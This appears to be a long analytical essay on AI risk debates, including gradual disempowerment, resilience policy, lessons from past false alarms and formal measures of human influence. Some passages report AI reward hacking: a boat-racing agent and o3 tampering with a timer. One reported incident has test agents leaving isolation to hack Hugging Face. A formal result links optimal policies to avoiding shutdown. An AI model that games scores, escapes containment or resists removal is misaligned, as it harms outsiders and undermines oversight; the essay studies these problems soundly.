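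Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if we don't know whether the true risk is zero and further research could tell us. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and further measurements resolved whether it would hit. By contrast, more observation won't reveal whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems pursue their own goals at humanity's expense, the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. They also reject attempts to put a probability on it, because forecasters' estimates vary by orders of magnitude and aren't based on a record of similar events.

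They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to limit damage and adapt when something goes wrong, rather than restrict AI based on such estimates. That includes protecting the free press and fair labour markets, hiring technical experts into government, and setting up early-warning systems. These measures would help whether or not AI turned out to be dangerous. The two oppose policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as licences to build it, because these would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

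Narayanan and Kapoor share some of the concerns behind gradual disempowerment. They list job losses, inequality, concentration of power and democratic backsliding among the risks that become far more important if AI is a normal technology. They doubt these risks threaten humanity's existence but consider them extremely serious. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) added that they should have been clearer about the role of resilience in dealing with diffuse risks. Much of what Google DeepMind's paper leaves out is therefore close to the centre of their agenda, although they trace these risks to people and companies pursuing their own interests under capitalism.

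They have kept to this position in 2026. In their May essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they answer a writer who thinks that AI's dangers justify restrictions on what companies can release. They again prefer resilience, and discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in it. In July, Narayanan (2026) added an important qualification in *What will be left for us to work on?*, telling a machine-learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones.

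In September, Narayanan responded to figures Anthropic had published on how much of its own research AI was doing. He said the remaining human bottleneck is a good thing because it keeps people in control, and that they don't need to check every task as long as the process has enough points of oversight. A fully closed loop would worry him because it would remove those points, and he considers it a better target for regulation than thresholds of computing power or harm. He is therefore willing to regulate something before it has done damage, provided it is specific enough for a regulator to recognise.

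*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but objects that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. This objection may be true, but it is hard to act on.

Gradual disempowerment is a harder case for them. Resilience depends on journalists, voters, unions and officials who can notice a problem and respond to it, and their influence would be shrinking. The point about adoption is also less reassuring here. A system that misreads its instructions would fail its early trials, but the housing system would pass them, and its good record could persuade the official to stop reading the files.

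Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a weakening press or electorate is a reason to strengthen it now, and that they do ask policymakers to stay ready to change course. That answer seems right for as long as policymakers, and the public that pressures them, can still act.

### Present harms and the boundaries of AI safety

Another group of critics, many of them AI ethics researchers, objects that talk of future harms draws limited funding and political attention away from people whom AI already harms through biased decisions, surveillance or poor working conditions. The applicant whom the housing system wrongly ranks last, for example, needs somewhere to sleep this week. A company may also find it more comfortable to discuss a catastrophe in 2040 than this year's discrimination complaints.

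Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe in *What Is AI Safety?* how the boundaries of a field can influence whom governments consult as experts and which research gets taken seriously, without anyone intending it. Most AI safety researchers would say that their field tries to prevent harm from AI, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice many of them use the term "AI safety" only for work on catastrophic risks from future systems and treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal.

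Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to take its own definition literally, so that a research project would belong to AI safety "just in case it is aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI. Researchers would then judge work on social and catastrophic harms by its merits, and researchers on both kinds of harm would have a voice in political discussions.

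It is difficult to show that attention to future harms displaces attention to present ones, because we can't observe what would have happened otherwise. Someone who funds research on superintelligence might otherwise have spent the money on something unrelated to AI. Some work also helps with both present and future harms. If a housing office recorded how often applicants got a decision overturned, the records would help people who were refused a flat this year and, over ten years, would help show whether the public was losing influence over the office. Still, the critics don't have to prove that displacement happens everywhere, and a legislature with time for only one AI bill does have to choose which harms to prioritize.

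The broader definition would include gradual disempowerment in AI safety, but it would not determine how much attention the problem deserves. Researchers who compare harms on their merits will usually favor one with victims and case files over one with neither. Casper and colleagues' complaint about easily measured effects would then apply within AI safety itself. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could fairly respond that an uneven comparison is better than excluding one of the harms in advance.

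### Conditional commitments

People who disagree about whether a danger will appear may still agree on what to do if it does. A conditional commitment, or if-then commitment, is a promise to take a specified measure if specified evidence appears. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, defended the idea during the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

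The newsletter takes its example from Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach. Suppose a future AI model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Its developer could release it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it. Until a model has that capability, the company only has to write a plan and keep testing, so if the sceptics are right, the restrictions never take effect. Bommasani and colleagues propose a similar blueprint, which matches policy responses to conditions that may arise.

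Supporters differ over whether companies should make the promises voluntarily, governments should write them, or governments should require companies to write their own and keep them, as SB 1047 would have done. Transformer's writer preferred the last option. He thought too little was known to fix the details in law, but that companies under competitive pressure would ignore promises nobody made them keep.

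Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional commitments, once included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's original pledge depended on whether it could make its models safe, which doesn't depend on its rivals' position. There is still a respectable argument for the change, since, as Shah and colleagues observe, one careful developer's restraint may not accomplish much if a careless one races ahead. Although Anthropic changed its promise openly instead of ignoring it, the episode supports Transformer's case for enforcement, because the written pledge let outsiders see the retreat but couldn't prevent it.

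Writing such a commitment for a slow, diffuse harm raises further problems. In the weapons example, the company that controls the model can test for the danger before release and carry out the remedy. A single office could come close to this. Every quarter, the city could slip 20 files with deliberately wrong recommendations into the housing officials' work and correct any mistakes before they reach an applicant. If the officials caught fewer than 15 of them two quarters in a row, they would have to decide a fifth of all files without the AI until they improved. The numbers are invented, but the trigger and the remedy are clear, and the city has the power to apply both.

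A commitment for a whole country is much harder to write. A government might promise to act if labour's share of economic output fell by ten percentage points. Such a fall could have many causes, and by then workers might already have lost much of their bargaining power. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the government would also have to keep its promise just as it was starting to need its citizens less. A court or some other body outside the government would have to enforce the promise, and lawmakers would have to give that body the power to do so well in advance.

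Narayanan's closed loop is a more practical trigger because it concerns a recognisable process at a few companies. He welcomed OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". A rule based on this trigger would protect human agency over the development of AI, but it would not help the housing office.

### Speed, reversibility and the burden of proof

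The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims in *The Three AI Pills* that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future AI will be able to do. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Someone can believe that AI will automate most AI research without believing that superintelligence will follow within a few years.

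The evidence on the pace of AI progress is mixed. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, describes a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, but the data are not public and the measure of progress is Anthropic's own. The post also summarises the view of the technology writer Ramez Naam, who sees no general acceleration yet and finds that AI automates only short pieces of research. If METR is right, the case for preparing before the evidence arrives is stronger. If the effects take decades, institutions have longer to observe and adapt, though a slow loss of human influence is also easier to miss.

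Resilience makes most sense for harms from which people can recover. Shah and colleagues reject "observe and mitigate" because some harms would leave no chance to recover, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that a slow harm could do the same. Researchers could study this part of the disagreement now by finding offices that tried to take work back from an AI system and recording how long it took, what it cost, and whether anyone still knew how to do the job.

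The burden of proof is more a matter of principle. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on whoever wants to restrict AI, because they think a liberal state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Shah and colleagues expect developers to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe, at least against misuse and misalignment. Casper and colleagues ask companies for information now and leave proof for later. Neither side can currently prove its case about gradual disempowerment, so the choice of who bears the burden could decide the whole dispute.

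## How earlier warnings turned out

Supporters of early action on AI tend to cite asbestos, while opponents tend to cite health scares that came to nothing. A fair test would list every warning anyone gave about a new technology and count how often the harm was real, but nobody has made such a list. Existing reviews start either from harms that turned out to be real or from alarms that somebody has called false.

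### Hazards that people recognised late

The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, works back from the harms of 14 hazards to the first warning about each. Reports of injuries from radiation date from 1896. A credible warning about asbestos came in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The first warning about CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came in 1974.

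The agency attributes part of the delay to how the losses are distributed. Preventing a harm usually imposes a definite loss on known people fairly soon, while the losses from doing nothing are vaguer, more spread out and later. In the invented housing office, a supplier would notice a lost contract the same day, but applicants who slowly lost influence over the office might never work out what had happened.

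These cases, like Casper and colleagues' tobacco comparison, include only warnings that proved right. The European Environment Agency acknowledged this gap, and its second volume added a chapter on false alarms. PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, counts five cases in that volume in which people responded quickly to a warning and benefited.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

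The editors of the first volume asked industry representatives for examples of precaution that proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation, most of them from four works about exaggerated scares.

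A case counted as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a label. Later evidence also had to give at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. The full list of cases breaks down as follows.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
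| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| The critics looked at only some of the risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| Real false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were all American. They led to a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, a long refusal to approve food irradiation, and extra corn planting in 1971 against a crop disease that came back much more weakly than expected.

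Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not hold regulators back. Their count is too weak to support that because it covers only alleged cases of over-regulation, of which four in 88 held up under a strict check. Measuring how often precaution goes wrong would require a list of all precautionary measures, including those no critic wrote about.

The strict check also lowers the number of false alarms, because it is very hard to show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. So a case can stay among the 32 unsettled ones for decades without counting as a false alarm. Among the cases where Hansen and Tickner reached a verdict on the risk itself, four were false alarms and 28 were real risks, a false alarm rate of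 one in eight.

Regulators never acted on some alarms, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which large studies did not bear out. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the case fails the first test. But most people would call the claim a false alarm, and a harmful one, because for a while fewer British parents had their children vaccinated.

The volume also openly favours precaution. A later chapter, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, attributes opposition to "vested interests" and to scientists who are too attached to conventional paradigms. Hansen and Tickner published their whole list so that others could re-sort it, and they accept that the results might differ. Food-safety agencies would probably disagree with listing monosodium glutamate, the flavour enhancer, among the real risks. The review is still useful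 when someone cites a list of famous "scares", because it shows that many of them were not false alarms.

### The swine flu vaccination

The 1976 warning of a flu epidemic in the United States was an expensive false alarm. That January, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Widely held theories about flu cycles suggested that a major epidemic was due. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

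About 40 million of 200 million people received the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million.

A member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, which was in effect a conditional commitment. The committee never properly discussed it. According to one account, the official in charge and a few colleagues dismissed the idea during a break, because people could die in the time it took to distribute the doses. They had some reason to worry about this, since doctors in the 1957 epidemic had given only about a quarter of the doses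 before the massive outbreaks began.

Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision to vaccinate was wrong, given what scientists knew at the time. That seems right about producing the vaccine, but less clearly right about injecting it, because the programme went ahead after a small British trial on volunteers and an American study on monkeys had suggested that the virus was mild.

### When the harm never appears

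A successful precaution can look like a false alarm. Producers have long used nitrites to cure bacon, partly because nitrites prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. American regulators decided against a ban, but in 1978 they made bacon producers use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar substance, which hinders the formation of these compounds. Within about a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of them. Two critics later put the episode among the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times".

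If the rule prevented some cancers, nobody can name the people it protected, but the producers' costs are in their accounts. We would see no harm whether the precaution worked or there had been nothing to prevent.

One way to tell the difference is to measure a step between the cause and the harm. Inspectors could test bacon for the compounds. Scientists could measure the thinning of the ozone layer, so the case for restricting CFCs did not depend on waiting for skin cancers. The destruction of the ozone layer is nonetheless one of the 88 alleged false alarms. Another way is to look at what happened in a place that took no precautions.

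Without evidence of that sort, anyone whose prediction fails can excuse it by saying that the warning prevented the harm. Suppose the housing office makes its officials decide one file in twenty without the AI system, and ten years later they still judge well. The rule may have preserved their judgment, or it may never have been at risk.

### Hazards that AI researchers described in 2016

AI safety has its own short record of warnings. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described five ways a badly designed AI system might cause accidents. Their running example was an imaginary cleaning robot.

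The best known of the five is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. A robot that earns a reward for seeing no mess could switch off its cameras. Amodei and colleagues supported the warning with an earlier experiment, in which a computer search for a circuit that could keep time produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer.

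Confirmation came within months, when OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (December 2016) described an AI system that was supposed to learn a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the system steered the boat in circles around a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

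That example was a toy, but by 2025 the same thing was happening in systems that people used for work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's model o3 was asked to make a program run faster and tampered with the timer, so that the program appeared fast however long it took. METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's attempts on one set of research tasks, but in less than 1% on a larger and more varied set. METR thought that much of the difference came from whether the model could see how the scoring worked. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations and distinguish tests from real use. Both behaviors make safety testing less reliable.

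Another of the five problems was distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions unlike those it learned from. Amodei and colleagues worried that a robot trained in offices might behave dangerously in a factory. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported a medical example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. In three of five comparisons, their systems did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. The systems could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, which could help them estimate the likelihood of pneumonia without finding any sign of it. This is only a modest success for the prediction, because statisticians had long known about the general problem.

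The 2016 paper also warned of side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way, because its reward gives the vase no value. Something similar happened on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could attack computer systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company with no part in the test. METR thought the agents did this mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

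In this incident, the agents pursued a score and harmed an outsider whom the score didn't account for. The incident goes beyond the scenario in the 2016 paper, which involved one robot in one building rather than hundreds of agents working together. The test called for hacking, but it was surprising that so many agents hacked outside the test.

The evidence took some days to emerge. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A gradual loss of human influence would presumably take much longer to trace than this attack, which was sudden and had a victim and written records.

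### AI warnings that were premature or remain unproven

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but declined to release the full version because it worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a small version first, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then, OpenAI said, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Two recent computer science graduates had already built and released their own copy in August, using about $50,000 of computing.

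The 2019 warning was wrong about GPT-2, or at least nobody has shown that it was right. It was more accurate about language models in general. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals now use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail, although systematic data on how often are scarce. Counting the warning as a success on that basis would be too generous, because if any later harm could vindicate an early warning, no warning could ever be proved wrong. A warning about a particular model in a particular year should count as premature if that model turns out to be harmless.

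The precaution itself did little harm, however. It delayed the full release of one model by nine months, OpenAI could end the delay at any time, and the staged release gave people time to look for misuse. Outside researchers had to wait to study the full model, but this was minor compared with the harms of the swine flu programme.

Forecasts about the 2024 elections were more ambitious. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, based on a survey of almost 1,500 experts, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. It pointed to how easily AI could now produce fakes and how many people were about to vote. Journalists and politicians talked of the first "deepfake elections" (deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or sound).

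Some AI fakes appeared in the 2024 elections, but not in the numbers people had warned of. In January, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Meta said in December that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections for a Knight Institute essay, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half involved no intention to deceive, such as a candidate using AI to translate a speech. They judged that most of the deceptive ones would have been easy to make without AI.

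This evidence has gaps. Meta was reporting on itself, and its fact-checkers could count only the fakes they recognised. Kapoor and Narayanan relied on a list of cases that journalists had noticed, and such a list can't be used to measure the effect on votes. Technology companies had also promised in February 2024 to detect and label election fakes, so some precautions may have worked. Still, the people who forecast that fakes would do serious damage in 2024 should have to show that damage, and so far they haven't. The result is weaker evidence about AI that persuades people in other ways. Bengio and colleagues note that in experiments AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content.

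Biological weapons are the hardest of these cases to judge, because one success could kill a great many people. In 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards, after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting a series of real laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

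The models didn't help on the main outcome, but with 153 participants, those percentages come to only about four people in one group and five in the other. A trial of this size could easily miss a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models, despite passing written biology tests, did not make beginners competent at lab work. The 2025 safeguards were a response to uncertainty, so the trial doesn't prove they were unnecessary, and it reduced that uncertainty only for the models of that time. AI companies have since released far more capable ones, so establishing whether the danger has arrived in 2026 would require a new trial.

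### What 272 experts expect

When there is little to measure, researchers can ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, using a Delphi study, a survey in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. They recruited 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025.

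The experts rated 24 risks, though each person rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, looking five years ahead. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once assuming that nobody would add any AI-specific precautions, and once assuming that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts.

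On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new precautions. AI systems with dangerous capabilities had the highest figure, 21.5%, and the concentration of power had 18%. With precautions, every risk still had at least a 5% chance, and five remained above 10%. Loss of human agency was not one of those five, so the experts' estimate for it was between 5% and about 10%. It was also not among the five risks with the highest average severity without new precautions.

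One panellist estimated the risk at 10% without precautions and 5% with them, and gave gradual disempowerment as a reason. Another expected the topic to be badly neglected over the next five years, even though people might still be able to do something about it then.

These figures need careful interpretation. Saeri and colleagues defined the risk as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control, in ways that could leave people feeling disempowered or mentally weaker. This definition combines delegation, loss of control and a feeling. None of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale was loss of agency itself, so an expert had to score it as something like damage to civil rights or democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the scale may suit security threats better than gradual social change. Five years is also a short time for such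 change, so a person could be very worried about disempowerment by 2050 and still give it a low score.

"Catastrophic" also covers a wide range of outcomes. One panellist seems to have spread the $100 billion over five years, and wrote that financial scams using AI already exceed $20 billion a year. On that reading, a catastrophe would only require current losses to continue, and a 10% chance of it would be oddly low. Other panellists were presumably thinking of a million deaths.

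The panel may also lean towards worry. Some members volunteered, and all of them rated risks in their own field. Earlier research found that experts on a danger often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. Saeri and colleagues say their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

A survey like this can help a funder choose what to study first, and the written reasons show where experts disagree. It can't replace observation, and the opinions of two hundred people who have read the same few papers are not independent of each other. At least one panellist used the phrase "gradual disempowerment", so citing the panel as independent support for that hypothesis would be partly circular.

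### What the record supports

These cases are not enough to estimate how often AI warnings come true, because different examples would give a different impression. Reward hacking and GPT-2 are well known because they make good stories, while most of the many predictions people made in talks, blog posts and funding applications have been lost.

Warnings about how AI systems would behave seem to have been more accurate than warnings about how people would act, although there are very few cases to compare. The most accurate 2016 warnings were of the first kind, and researchers could check them by running the system. The warnings about GPT-2 and the 2024 elections depended on what criminals, platforms and voters would do, and they were less accurate. Gradual disempowerment is mostly a claim about society, so the success of the reward-hacking prediction adds little to its credibility. The 2024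 warnings are also weak evidence against it, since a forecast about one year's elections tells us little about a process that might take decades.

Past cases are a better guide to what kind of precaution to choose. OpenAI's staged release did little harm when the danger failed to appear, whereas the swine flu programme had vaccinated 40 million people before anyone could find out whether they needed the vaccine. Both cases fit Collingridge's advice to make mistakes easy to correct.

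Researchers can also start to fix the lack of a full list by writing down their predictions, each with a date and a test. For the housing office, an invented example might be that by the end of 2030, officials who have used the system for three years will catch fewer than half of the deliberately wrong recommendations slipped into their files. A critic could predict that they will catch most of them. Whoever was wrong would then find it hard to claim that they had meant something else.

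## Mathematical measures of human influence

The prediction about wrong recommendations is testable because both sides can agree on what counts as catching one, but they haven't agreed on what would show that an institution or a society had lost influence. A mathematical model can help even before there are data, because whoever writes it has to define exactly what counts as a loss. The definition may be bad, but critics can then look for cases where it gives the wrong answer.

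### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux base their model on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of members who can settle a choice if they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if it would lose that power when any one member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed in a group, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

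Suppose a committee of five people sets the housing office's rules by majority vote. Any three members can pass a rule, and there are ten possible groups of three, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. The city then starts giving seats to AI systems.

| Seats held by AI systems | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
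| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same throughout, and only their composition changes. The first AI seat reduces the all-human count the most, from ten to four. With two AI seats, the three remaining people can still pass anything on their own, but only if they all agree. With three, the people need an AI system's vote to pass anything, while the AI systems can pass anything without the people.

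Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement. In human disenfranchisement, people leave a decision and nobody replaces them. If the city cut the committee to three people, there would be only three minimal coalitions of two members each. All three coalitions would consist only of humans, so their composition alone would not show the loss.

The remaining pathway is agenda control. Suppose people hold all five committee seats, but an AI system chooses which two of ten draft rules the committee votes on. There are still ten all-human coalitions, but none can pass the other eight rules. Whether the metrics reflect this depends on which choices we count, because a coalition is decisive for particular choices. If we count all ten drafts, even the whole committee isn't decisive for the eight that the AI system left out. The definition can therefore cover agenda control, but only if somebody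 has a list of all ten drafts.

Advice also complicates the count. If three of the five members always vote as an AI system recommends, the system in effect decides everything, but the formal count is still ten all-human coalitions. A useful count would have to be based on who forms the views, which is much harder to find out than who casts the votes.

### The end state and the way back

The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If every decision needs the approval of both the committee's chair and an AI system, and of nobody else, those two are the only minimal coalition. Even a decision to remove the AI system would need the system's approval. Boudreaux similarly told RAND that the end state might be irreversible because the AI systems would have to decide to hand power back.

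Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a group is from this end state, but the distance could be misleading unless the composition of the coalitions is also considered. A jury that must be unanimous has a single minimal coalition, made up of all twelve jurors, and nobody would say that they had lost their agency. A committee of five AI systems that votes by majority has ten minimal coalitions, so it is not in the end state, although people have no say. (If the five were copies of one model and always voted alike, it would make more sense to count them as one.)

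Based on their metrics, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. On the housing committee, a minimum of three human seats would ensure that people could always pass a rule without an AI system's vote, but it would do nothing about an AI system that chose the drafts. They also want organisations to track the make-up of coalitions over time, and researchers to develop evaluations of how AI systems affect human decision-making. In June 2026 Boudreaux told RAND that work had begun on such "agency audits", which governments or companies could use whenever a new model came out.

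They also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires people with the expertise and institutional knowledge to do it. This is probably their most useful recommendation, because a count of coalitions doesn't measure skill. For example, the table would show a complete recovery if the city took back all the seats and gave them to five people who had never written a housing rule.

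An economic model in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026) suggests one way the expertise could disappear. In the model, good decisions need both a community's shared general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. People who make an effort to learn also add to the shared knowledge, but good advice from AI gives them less reason to make that effort. According to the Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary of the research, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in the model, while very accurate AI does more harm than good, and there can be a tipping point. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its result depends on its assumptions about why people learn. Still, it gives organisations a reason to test their staff's skills while the AI system is working well.

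### Counting the outcomes within reach

Agenda control limits the outcomes a group can bring about, so another approach is to count those outcomes instead of coalitions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure of this kind from information theory, called empowerment, in 2005. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes their description of empowerment as "how much control or influence" an agent has. The agent may be a person, an animal or a robot.

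The definition uses mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If A stands for a person's actions and S for the state of the world afterwards, then

empowerment = max I(A; S),

where I is the mutual information and the maximum is taken over all the ways she might choose her actions. When each action reliably leads to one outcome, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can reach. Eight outcomes give 3 bits, two give 1 bit, and one gives 0. The housing committee, if its members act together, has about 3.3 bits with ten drafts. The AI system's shortlist of two cuts this to 1 bit, although the coalition count stayed the same.

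*Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, explains that empowerment depends on what people could do, not on what they actually do, because it is defined as a maximum. The housing official who signs every recommendation keeps all her empowerment as long as a refusal would still change the outcome. This matches the difference between delegating a decision and losing control of it. But her empowerment would also stay the same if she stopped forming her own view.

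Unreliable actions lower the empowerment score. Suppose the official either grants or refuses a flat. If her choice always takes effect, she has 1 bit. If a computer fault randomly reverses one decision in ten, she has about 0.53 bits, and if it reverses half of them she has none, because the outcome no longer depends on her choice. If the fault reverses every decision, she has 1 bit again. The score is the same whether she knows about the fault and could enter the opposite of what she wants, or doesn't know and refuses everyone she means to help.

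### Bringing in people's goals

Empowerment counts every outcome equally, including ones that nobody would want. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define a measure called POWER that takes goals into account. They used it to study AI systems and proved that, in many environments, a system with most goals does best by keeping its options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. POWER can also be used for people.

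POWER is how well an agent would do on average, over many possible goals, if it acted in the best way for each. The full formula also gives less weight to later rewards and leaves out the value of the starting position. Suppose each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1. Someone stuck with one outcome gets 1/2 on average, while someone who can pick the better of two gets 2/3. With k outcomes, all equally easy to reach, the average is k/(k + 1), which is 8/9 for eight. Going from eight outcomes to two cuts empowerment from three bits to one but reduces POWER by only a quarter, because the first few options add the most to POWER.

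POWER depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues note that if the only goal is to end up in a dead end, the dead end has the highest possible POWER. This is a serious problem for a measure of disempowerment, because AI systems might change what people want. If a recommendation system persuaded people to want only what it offered, an average over their new goals would show them gaining power.

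Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count a wide range of goals that a person might have, whether or not she has them now. For each goal they estimate C, the chance that she would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her power is then

power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …).

Heitzig and Potham allow other exponents above 1, but argue that 2 is a natural choice. If a person can reach k goals for certain, the measure gives her log₂ k bits, the same as her empowerment. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, whereas a choice between two coin tosses gives 0 bits if the tosses have four different possible results, each with a 50% chance when she picks that toss.

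C differs from the earlier measures mainly because it depends on how the person would really behave, including her mistakes, her knowledge and what she expects of other people. A long menu can therefore reduce her power. Under the paper's formula and an invented error rate, a person who finds what she wants on a menu of eight options 74% of the time has 2.1 bits of power. With 19 options she succeeds 53% of the time and has 2.4 bits, the maximum for any menu length. With 100 options she succeeds 17% of the time and has 1.5 bits, although her empowerment would be 6.6 bits.

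Heitzig and Potham also consider how to combine the power of different people. If we added up everyone's bits, a dictator's gains could hide everybody else's losses. In an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they give so much weight to the least powerful that if one person loses her last bit, no gain to anyone else who already has at least 1 bit can make up for it. This weighting is a moral judgement, and people who accept the rest of the mathematics could still reject it.

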